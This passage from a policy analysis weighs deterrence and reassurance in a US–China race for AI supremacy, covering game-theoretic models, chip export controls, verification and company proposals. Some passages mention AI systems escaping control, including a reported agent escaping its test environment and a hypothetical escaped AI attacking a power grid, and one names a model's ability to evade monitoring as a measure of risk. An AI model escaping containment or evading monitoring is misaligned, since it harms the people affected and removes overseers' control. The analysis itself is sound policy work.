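Suppose that deploying a system costs 10, that it has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that a catastrophe would cost every state 100. In Tan's model, deploying first beats waiting if the prize exceeds 12.5, but a state can expect a net gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Between these values, each state would rather deploy at an expected loss than let its rival go first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the catastrophe cost 1,000, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to 262.5.

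The same thing can happen to the frightened leader. An R of −30 could come from a 50 percent chance that the rival succeeds and a loss of 60 if it does. If the rival's system also had a 35 percent chance of escaping control and costing the leader 100, R would fall to −37. Acting, at −33, would again look better. (This is a simplification, because the rival might cause a disaster even if the leader raced.)

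The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different things about what restraint achieves. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will continue, while Roussel and colleagues allow both states to pause. Tan acknowledges that a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the period before a race begins, also finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Fear of losing control should therefore restrain leaders who think their own restraint will reduce the danger, but it will have much less effect on those who expect their rivals to carry on.

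In Tan's model, the state that waits also cannot sabotage or threaten its rival. The model therefore shows that fear of a shared disaster may not stop a race, but it does not test whether a foreign threat could.

Fear of an AI catastrophe can even make leaders hurry. If they think their own engineers are 10 percentage points more likely than a rival's to keep a system under control, they have an extra reason to go first. In Tan's model, this belief adds 10 to the value of going first if a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and 100 if it would do 1,000. Tan finds similar reasoning in public statements by the heads of several American AI companies. Warning people who reason this way about the danger could make them race faster.

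Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to establish in 2023. This evidence doesn't show what Xi or Trump believes, and a government sacrifices far less by founding an institute than by giving up a chance of supremacy.

### When the leader wants to dominate

An ambitious leader might value supremacy at 200 and see no danger in holding back, so R is 0. Under the original threat, acting is worth 80 − 45, or 35. Reassurance changes nothing, because this leader was not afraid to begin with. Cutting the chance of success to 0.2 makes acting worth −5, so the leader holds back.

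The table compares the ambitious leader with the frightened one, again assuming that punishment can follow success as well as failure. Each cell gives the value of acting, then the value of restraint.

| Change to the original situation | Frightened leader | Ambitious leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 against −30: acts | 35 against 0: acts |
| Punishment rises from 90 to 150 | −35 against −30: holds back | 5 against 0: acts |
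| Chance of success falls to 0.2 | −25 against −30: acts | −5 against 0: holds back |
| Reassurance makes restraint look safe | −5 against 0: holds back | 35 against 0: acts |
| Chance of success falls to 0.2, and reassurance raises the frightened leader's R to −20 | −25 against −20: holds back | −5 against 0: holds back |

Suppose planners mistake a frightened leader for an ambitious one and threaten enough sabotage to cut the chance of success to 0.2. The leader continues, and now has evidence that foreign governments are hostile. If the planners then carry out the threat, they may start a conflict with a state that would have accepted a safe way to stop.

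Planners who mistake an ambitious leader for a frightened one might slow their own program to show good faith. If that raised the leader's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, the value of acting would rise from 35 to 55. The planners' country could lose its independence as a result, which may be why governments tend to assume that a rival is ambitious.

Planners who cannot tell which leader they face could both make success less likely and make restraint safer. In the example, this deters both leaders, and it requires a smaller cut in the chance of success than deterring the frightened leader without reassurance. The reassurance has to be credible, however. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) surveys ways a leading state could make it credible, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow and changing the state's war powers.

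### If supremacy comes slowly

In all these examples, a state either wins supremacy or doesn't, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single advance may bring a decisive advantage. A state whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large gap would also be hard to keep, because rivals can steal models or train their own on a leader's output. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rated the security of AI companies at two or three on a five-level scale, too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model.

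AI that improves itself rapidly could still open a large gap before rivals caught up. One reply is that such rapid progress would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

If supremacy is likely to be partial or temporary, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. Suppose B falls to 60 and the frightened leader's R rises to −10. Under the original threat, acting is then worth 24 − 45, or −21, which is lower than R, so the leader holds back without any further threat or promise. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

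But a leader who expects a sudden and total victory will still use the larger numbers. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if such a strike were impossible. Evidence that supremacy would come slowly could therefore help deter a leader, but only if it came from a source the leader trusted.

### Leaders who do not calculate

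Heads of government are unlikely to multiply probabilities by invented values. MIRI thinks a cautious leadership might refuse the gamble even if the calculation favored it, but that the novelty of superintelligence or political pressure at home could lead others to take risks they would normally refuse. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats a country as a single player, whereas American presidents work within a four-year election cycle and may put short-term results first.

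Some leaders may not be weighing options. Payne asks whether an opponent can back down, and a leader who would lose office by doing so may not be able to. The formula can represent this with a very low R, but planners would still have to find out that the leader is in this position. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction does not need to be deterred until some event changes that leader's mind.

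These objections rule out using the exact thresholds. Nobody could know that a leader would stop at a 35 percent risk of losing control but not at 30 percent. The comparisons between leaders assume only that leaders consider what will happen if they act and if they do not, and that large changes in either can affect their choice. If so, a leader who fears the consequences of holding back will be harder to deter by punishment than one who feels safe, other things being equal, and reassurance will do little to sway a leader who was never afraid.

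A threat could outweigh the prize of AI supremacy for at least some leaders. Every threat would fail only if every leader valued supremacy without limit or saw restraint as worse than trying, failing and being punished. Some leaders may see restraint that way. A government might still deter them if it could credibly threaten a severe enough punishment, but they would still have their reason for racing.

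## Choosing what to threaten

A government that wants to restrain a rival's AI program must decide what to threaten. The usual rule is to threaten whatever the rival's leader values most. President Carter's officials followed it in Presidential Directive 59, which targeted Soviet leaders' political control and military forces. The rule suited that case partly because attacking the United States would have exposed both to retaliation instead of protecting them.

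Threatening what a rival leader values most may also make AI supremacy more attractive to that leader, because supremacy might offer protection. A leader who achieved it could perhaps ignore every later threat.

### Four things to put at risk

| Object of the threat | How it works | How credible it is | What the rival could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI program | Denial | Fairly credible for covert interference, much less for open attack | Hide, protect or duplicate the work, or attack the other side's program |
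| Chips and markets | Denial if the rival loses computing power, punishment if it loses trade | Very credible, because governments already do it | Find other suppliers, build its own, withhold materials |
| Military assets | Punishment | Weak unless the rival attacks someone | Put forces on alert, strike back |
| The regime's political control | Punishment | Weak against a nuclear power | Tighten control at home, pursue AI faster |

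A threat to sabotage the program, as in MAIM, fits the act it is meant to stop, and the government making it does not need to know why the rival's leader wants supremacy. The threat can slow a program even if nobody carries it out, because protecting against sabotage takes time and money. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a large underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. But the rival can retaliate with sabotage of its own. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the American share of the world's deployed AI computing power at more than 70 percent, so the United States would have more to lose than China in such an exchange.

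Cutting off chips or trade takes only a regulation and carries less risk of war. *Beyond ‘Cyber’ in Deterrence*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, recommends sanctions and conditions on market access in response to hostile cyber activity, which also usually falls short of war. But China can retaliate effectively. According to SemiAnalysis, it cut off rare earth minerals and magnets in response to American controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia chip sales to restart the shipments. Chinese leaders have seen Washington retreat once, so they have reason to expect it to do so again.

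Few leaders would believe that the United States would sink a warship because a company had started a training run. US Strategic Command warns that an adversary with enough at stake may act despite American military superiority. Threats against military assets are more believable as a response to an attack using AI, but by then the rival may already have the supremacy the threats were meant to prevent. A government can also make supremacy less valuable without threatening anything, by making its own forces harder to find and disable.

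A government could threaten a regime's political control by getting uncensored news to its citizens, exposing corruption among its leaders or, in a war, attacking the leadership itself. If a ruler's main aim is to stay in power, this follows the usual rule of threatening what an adversary values most. But a leader who expects to lose everything has little reason to leave nuclear weapons unused, so the threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be dangerous. A rival could also respond to the milder forms by interfering in a democracy's elections.

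The rule therefore favors some of the least credible threats. Threats against the program or its chips reduce the program's chance of success. That can deter both ambitious and frightened leaders, even if they care more about something else.

### What chip controls have slowed

American export controls are the best available evidence about denial. The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in 2022, and it also restricts the equipment and memory Chinese companies need to make their own. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls really target advanced AI, which needs enormous computing power, rather than the chip industry itself.

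The controls have coincided with a large gap in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which gives Huawei less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output of computing power.

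Memory is the immediate obstacle. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign supplies. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

By then, the weakness of each chip will matter more. The controls keep the most advanced circuit-printing machines out of China, and Chinese replacements probably won't be ready until after 2030. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will remain around four years behind for the rest of the decade.

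### Competing estimates

Nvidia gave the US government a more alarming forecast in a 2025 report, while it was seeking permission to sell advanced chips to China. It warned that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed shut out, and that Huawei had the flexibility to meet global demand. The Wire China obtained the report and compared its figures with others, including those of Chris McGuire, a former official who helped design the controls and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips* covers a CFR analysis with lower production figures.

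| Source of estimate | Huawei's AI chips in 2025 | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1 million | Not given |
| Lutnick | 200,000 advanced chips for all of China | Not given |
| CFR analysis, reported by Tom's Hardware | 200,000 to 300,000 | About 2 percent through the second half of the decade |
| McGuire | 800,000, near the top of the range | 5.3 percent in 2025 |
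| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Less than 4 percent in 2026 |

The production figures differ by a factor of five, which makes it hard to judge how well denial is working. Both still indicate that Huawei is far behind at present, because even a million of its chips would provide only a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power. Nvidia's report left out the difference in performance, which is also growing. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025, and projected that the ratio would reach seventeen by 2027.

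Nvidia had an obvious interest in making Huawei look strong, and McGuire has an interest in showing that the controls work. The independent researcher Lennart Heim makes an argument that does not depend on trusting either of them. Huawei reportedly obtained two to three million AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through illegal diversion, and Heim asks why it would have done so if it could have made that many itself.

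None of these estimates shows how far behind Huawei would be without the controls. McGuire credits the restrictions on manufacturing equipment with much of Nvidia's lead, and the shortages of memory and printing machines fit that explanation. But TSMC was ahead of its Chinese competitors before 2022, so the controls cannot explain the whole gap.

### What the controls have not stopped

Chinese chips are about four years behind, but the best public Chinese models are only four to nine months behind. One reason is that Chinese developers have not had to depend on Chinese chips. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that until November 2026 American rules let them rent Nvidia's top chips by the hour in data centers in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere. The Biden administration had written a rule limiting access to chips worldwide, but in early 2025 the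 Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the department did not replace the rule until November 16, 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies.

The record is therefore a poor test of the effects of complete denial, though it shows how hard complete denial is to arrange. Distillation and better algorithms have also helped Chinese developers get more from their chips.

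A chip shortage may limit the quality of a country's best model less than the number of copies it can run. If so, chip controls could matter more as AI takes over AI research, because each copy would be an extra researcher. A ranking of the best models would not show this effect.

### Whether the controls strengthened China's resolve

Nvidia has lost nearly all of its Chinese business. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, as saying the company had about 95 percent of the market before the controls. Huang has since put the share at zero. When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing was already steering companies toward domestic chips, and it kept the H200 out.

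That refusal is the strongest evidence that the controls hardened China's resolve, because the Chinese government turned down better chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, so the preference for domestic chips seems to come more from the government than from the engineers.

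China wanted to be self-sufficient before the controls, and its 2015 industrial plan, "Made in China 2025", called for more domestic chips. But the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would probably have bought from Nvidia otherwise, and they showed Beijing that Washington could cut off a supplier and then change its mind. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that the two companies should greatly expand their share of the AI server market.

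A ban on finished chips increases demand for Huawei's products, while a ban on chipmaking equipment limits how many Huawei can make. Washington could loosen one ban and keep the other, and much of the argument between Nvidia and its critics is about whether it should.

Self-sufficiency also weakens future threats. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts. If they are right, a complete ban on selling foreign accelerators to China would eventually cut off only a tenth of its supply. A government that uses this leverage early gains several years of delay but has less to threaten with later.

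### When a control is not a threat

An export control that stays in place whatever China does can slow its AI program but cannot deter it. Like the oil embargo on Japan, such a control leaves a leader who shows restraint worse off and offers no way to get it lifted. To deter China, Washington would have to say which step would lead to tighter controls, or which kind of restraint would lead to looser ones.

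The November 16 rule did neither. It requires a US license to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, although American companies running data centers there are exempt. Overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms must also get a license within 90 days or face restrictions later. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies don't need a license. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are in those businesses and also build competitive AI models, so the exemption could be large unless officials can tell what each system is used for.

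American officials then disagreed in public about the policy. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department, which normally runs export controls, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Trump said some officials wanted to be friendly with China and others wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said the rule showed that America was serious.

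China's commerce ministry said the rule broke agreements between the two leaders and promised countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, notes that the approaching deadline for a minerals deal gave China an obvious place to apply pressure. On November 19, two days after the ministry's warning, Trump and Xi met warmly in Shenzhen but didn't settle the dispute over chips, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi could reasonably have concluded that the controls were leverage in a trade negotiation. These exchanges would have given him no reason to think the controls had to do with how far Chinese companies went in automating AI research.

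### How a threat to a regime can backfire

Suppose a government believes that only nuclear weapons can protect it from an American attempt to overthrow it. If Washington talks about regime change to stop it from building them, the government will want the weapons more. Deliberate vagueness about regime change can have the same effect. Some analysts think North Korea and Iran reacted this way to the invasion of Iraq.

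AI supremacy could have the same appeal. In the earlier example, a secure leader saw a 0.4 chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 0.5 chance of a punishment with a severity of 90. Acting was worth −5 and restraint was worth 0, so the leader held back. Now suppose a foreign government threatens the regime, which raises the severity of the punishment to 150. If nothing else changed, acting would be worth 40 − 75, or −35, and deterrence would be stronger.

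But the leader now knows that a foreign power is prepared to overthrow the government, and that supremacy would remove the danger. Suppose the prize is now worth 150 to the leader, while the value of restraint has fallen to −30 because it leaves the regime exposed. Acting is then worth 60 − 75, or −15. This is better than −30, so the leader acts, even though the milder threat was enough to deter them.

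The threat fails because restraint has lost value. If the leader believed that holding back would keep the regime safe, restraint would still be worth 0 and the threat would work, even with the larger prize. That belief may be hard to create, given the distrust of American power that Delaney sees in Beijing.

The comparison with North Korea has limits. Everyone knew that nuclear weapons worked, but a leader who considers superintelligence science fiction will not look to it for protection. China also already has nuclear weapons to keep its government safe, so it has less need for AI supremacy, unless its leaders fear that American AI could disable those weapons.

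A threat to a regime can also fail if it is triggered too early. If North Korean leaders had already triggered it by invading the South, they would have little left to lose by using a nuclear weapon. Washington could instead emphasize in peacetime that an invasion would fail to unify the peninsula, and reserve the threat to the regime for deterring nuclear use.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose Washington threatened to bring down a rival's government for automating AI research. If the research went ahead anyway, the rival's leader would have no worse penalty to fear for turning the resulting system against American nuclear forces. Washington could instead threaten to cut off the rival's computing power if it automates the research, and reserve the gravest threat for an attack. But the milder threat may not stop the research, which is the step most likely to produce supremacy.

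### Who else hears the threat

When China fired missiles toward Taiwan before the island's 1996 elections, the United States sent aircraft carriers to the area, and the warning was clearly meant for China. Threats about AI are harder to aim because the chips, companies and data centers involved are spread across many countries.

The November rule was about China, but it also showed five other governments that Washington considered their countries likely routes for diversion. China used this in its reply. A Chinese official quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) calls the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was imposing its own law abroad. That complaint may appeal to governments that otherwise have no reason to side with China.

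Allies can react differently to the same threat. A threat to attack data centers in China might reassure a government that fears Chinese supremacy but alarm one that hosts American troops and expects China to retaliate on its territory. RUSI advises governments to state their red lines on cyber activity publicly, coordinate them with allies and plan the responses in advance. This would reduce surprises, but every ally consulted is likely to want changes, and the revised threat may no longer suit the leader it was meant to deter.

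Companies respond to what a threat does to their business. A warning about future chip sales gives a Chinese company a reason to switch to Huawei early, even if its government would have given in. American chipmakers also have a reason to lobby against the threat, as Nvidia did, and a foreign leader who sees the lobbying succeed will take the next warning less seriously.

The public at home must also find the threat acceptable. Americans would not tolerate a threat against terrorists' families or Islamic holy sites, even if it worked. Many might object just as strongly to blacking out a Chinese city to stop a data center. This limit is partly moral, but it also affects credibility, because a foreign leader can follow American politics and will discount a threat that voters would not let a president carry out.

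A private message would reach fewer people, but it may not stay private. The White House published President Bush's 1991 letter to Saddam Hussein within days. Planners may have to decide which leader matters most, fit the message to that leader and accept its effect on everyone else. That effect could be serious. If Washington tells Beijing that sabotage is a legitimate way to stop a dangerous AI program, leaders in Moscow may apply the same principle to American programs.

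## Making restraint acceptable to the rival

A frightened leader holds back only if doing so looks safe. In the earlier examples, a promise of safety restrained such a leader as much as a far heavier punishment did. However, a promise is easier to undermine than a threat. A government that threatens a rival's AI program while racing ahead with its own may look more capable of carrying out the threat, but each data center it builds makes its promise that the rival can safely stop harder to believe. Washington's declared aim of dominating AI gives Beijing another reason to doubt such a promise.

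### Why a promise may not last

A government has a commitment problem when it cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later have reason to break. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon described how this problem can lead a declining state to attack a rising one early, because the rising state cannot guarantee how it will behave once it is stronger.

Suppose Washington promises not to take advantage if China stops advancing its AI. At first Washington has good reason to keep its word. Dictating terms to China might bring a gain of 30, but Chinese retaliation would inflict a loss of 50, leaving Washington 20 worse off. China then stops, American companies continue, and the gap grows. Once the United States has a decisive lead, China might be able to inflict a loss of only 5. Breaking the promise would now bring a net gain of 25, and the president who made the promise may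 have left office.

Chinese leaders may believe that the president's offer is sincere and still refuse to stop, because his sincerity today does not determine what a stronger United States will want later. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Russia to react the same way to assurances that the United States would use superintelligence peacefully. The problem also makes war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive attack is particularly plausible when a state will not, or cannot, credibly commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

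Governments have seen disarmament end badly. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Libya abandoned its nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. A country that pauses its AI program keeps its researchers and its trained models, so it can restart more easily than Ukraine or Libya could have, though it would restart from further behind.

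The frightened leader in the earlier examples valued restraint at −30 and acting under the original threat at −5. The −30 could come from a 50 percent chance that the rival gains a decisive lead, a 60 percent chance that it then exploits that lead, and a loss of 100 if it does. A bare promise not to exploit the lead can lower only the 60 percent. Restraint becomes the better choice only if that figure falls below 10 percent, and few leaders would trust a rival's word that much.

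Several modest measures together could make restraint acceptable, even though the promise alone cannot. If limits on both countries halved the chance of a decisive lead, and some safeguard halved the chance of exploitation, restraint would be worth −7.5. Adding a benefit worth 5 would raise that to −2.5, which is enough for the leader to hold back.

### What could support the promise

Mutual limits address the growing gap because the state making the promise stops too. A limit set at the level of today's best American models would let China catch up before it had to stop. That would make China safer, but many Americans would oppose the limit for the same reason. Chinese leaders would worry that Washington might abandon the agreement. Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei this year, so American companies could then pull ahead long before Chinese companies could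 respond. An agreement that limited both countries' models equally would leave China relying on American goodwill unless it also covered chips, which are the advantage Washington is least willing to give up.

Inspection would let each side check that the other had stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. The time a chip takes to respond to signals from known places can show roughly where it is. Inspectors at a large site could then check how much of its computing power goes to training new models and how much to serving customers.

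The best evidence about a program is also what a competitor would most like to have. Anthropic said it redacted METR's study to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A Chinese inspector would presumably see much less than METR did.

METR's study also suggests a partial answer, because its evaluators could freely publish their broadest conclusions about risk. Inspectors could likewise see a great deal and report only whether a site had broken the rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that inspectors could check, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well staff oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This might satisfy the American public,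 but Beijing would also have to trust the evaluators and believe that no important work was going on elsewhere. Mazarr expects future computing power to come partly from linking many chips in complex networks, which would make visits to the largest sites less revealing.

A leading state could also offer its rival a share of AI's benefits, such as access to its best models, medical discoveries or income from AI services. These would make restraint more attractive, but the leading state could withdraw most of them whenever it liked. Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that it already discounts such benefits. Benefits that nobody could withdraw, such as chips already installed in China, would be more reassuring, but they would also help China catch up if it was only pretending to accept restraint.

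The remaining option is for each side to keep the ability to hurt the other. This addresses the commitment problem most directly, because China could then punish a broken promise itself. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable to sabotage. Mazarr wants both countries to be sure they can retaliate, as the nuclear powers were during the Cold War. These aims conflict, because the hiding and hardening that Mazarr recommends would protect AI projects from the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on.

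Either ability might disappear just when China needed it. If AI supremacy let the United States disable China's nuclear forces, the promise would lose its protection just as the United States became most tempted to break it. Fearon and Pimpale disagree about whether this could happen. A government would also have to persuade its own public to leave a very valuable industry exposed to foreign attack.

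Mazarr thinks Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He treats a formal pledge not to attack each other's AI programs as a baseline for further steps. The two governments could start with dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States could also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that other countries do not conclude it means to subjugate them. This would let Chinese leaders judge some of its behavior before it had a decisive lead, though they still could not know how it would behave afterwards.

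### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments reached their main AI agreement of 2026 during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

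The United States and China used different names for their AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is the U.S. administration's name for all AI.

If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could use an incident channel to explain what had happened before Beijing treated the attack as an act of war. A government whose training run had failed could also use the channel to ask about suspected sabotage before retaliating. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits anyone's AI program, opens a data center to inspection or guarantees the safety of a state that stops its program. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), also from ChinaTechNews,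 describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears of AI, while Xi said it must develop under human control.

### What companies proposed

The most ambitious proposals of 2026 came from the companies they would bind. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

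If American companies obeyed such limits, a Chinese leader would have less reason to fear a sudden leap. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also define their limits by comparing AI with people, which does not address a leader's fear of falling behind another country. American companies could respect every limit and still reach each one months before their Chinese competitors. A company also cannot promise how its government will use the most capable systems, and Altman and Brockman acknowledge in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing them.

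OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and if it always gives the right word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practices tasks and is rewarded for good results.

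OpenAI's chief scientist argued for this measure in a November post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and released the company's own scores, accepting that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

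A perplexity limit would apply even to a model trained with too little computing power to exceed a compute limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers a perplexity limit for roughly this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can change their scores by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with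 an index of overall capability (higher is better).

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but is well behind o3 in capability. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's prediction scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A 2023 limit barring companies from improving on GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

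Each company also measures loss with its own code, so a foreign government could compare how fast the companies' scores are falling but not the scores themselves. If two American companies both reported 0.75, Chinese officials could not tell which was ahead, or whether either had passed a common limit. They could learn more from Kaplan's preferred combination of measures, which includes a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, but this would require much closer inspection.

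### Slowing down alone or together

Companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped its test environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps require some sacrifice from the companies, so a foreign leader should take them more seriously than a speech. But six weeks is only about a seventh to a third of an American lead of four to nine months. Anthropic also wanted the time partly to protect its models from theft, which would hardly reassure a rival government that its own companies could keep up.

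In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and rejects a pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Chinese leaders would gain slower American progress at the frontier and a partner in avoiding accidents. But they would also learn that Washington meant to keep them behind, whether or not they showed restraint.

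Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, would offer Beijing much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a slowdown by one country could not last long enough.

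A third country may find it easier to propose terms. In the UK Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on November 30 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

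The compact is still a proposal. It would give Beijing a part in writing the rules and perhaps a way to accept checks without appearing to yield to Washington. Xi has already endorsed human control in principle, so he would give up little by agreeing to that part. Its announced subjects do not include a limit on one country's lead over another, which a frightened leader would want most.

### Whether reassurance helps the wrong leader

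Opponents of reassurance argue that an ambitious leader could exploit it by welcoming talks, accepting the other side's concessions and secretly continuing its AI program. The more completely everyone else stopped, the larger the lead a successful cheater would gain.

How well inspections deter cheating depends on how long the cheating takes, and faster AI research shortens that time. Suppose breaking an agreement is worth 100 to a leader who gets away with it, and a leader who is caught loses 60. The leader will cheat unless the inspectors' chance of noticing is above 62.5 percent. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of noticing in any three months, they have a 66 percent chance over nine months but only a 51 percent chance over six. The same inspections would therefore deter cheating that took nine months but not cheating that took six.

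Defenders of limits reply that governments can pair them with denial. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to "detect and deny violations". In the example, if a chip shortage meant a secret program succeeded only half the time, undetected cheating would be worth 50 instead of 100. Even the six-month cheater would then do better to comply. Denial also reassures a state that keeps the agreement, because it makes the other side less likely to win by breaking it.

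This answers the opponents only if each side can stop the other's violations. If only Washington could do so, Chinese leaders would still be relying on an American promise. The measures must also depend on what the rival does, so Washington would have to ease its chip controls after a successful inspection.

### Telling a frightened rival from one playing for time

An ambitious leader can copy any sign of good faith that requires no sacrifice, so an analyst should look for behavior that such a leader could fake only by giving up something important. Willingness to negotiate proves little, because any leader, ambitious or not, might accept or refuse an offer of inspections.

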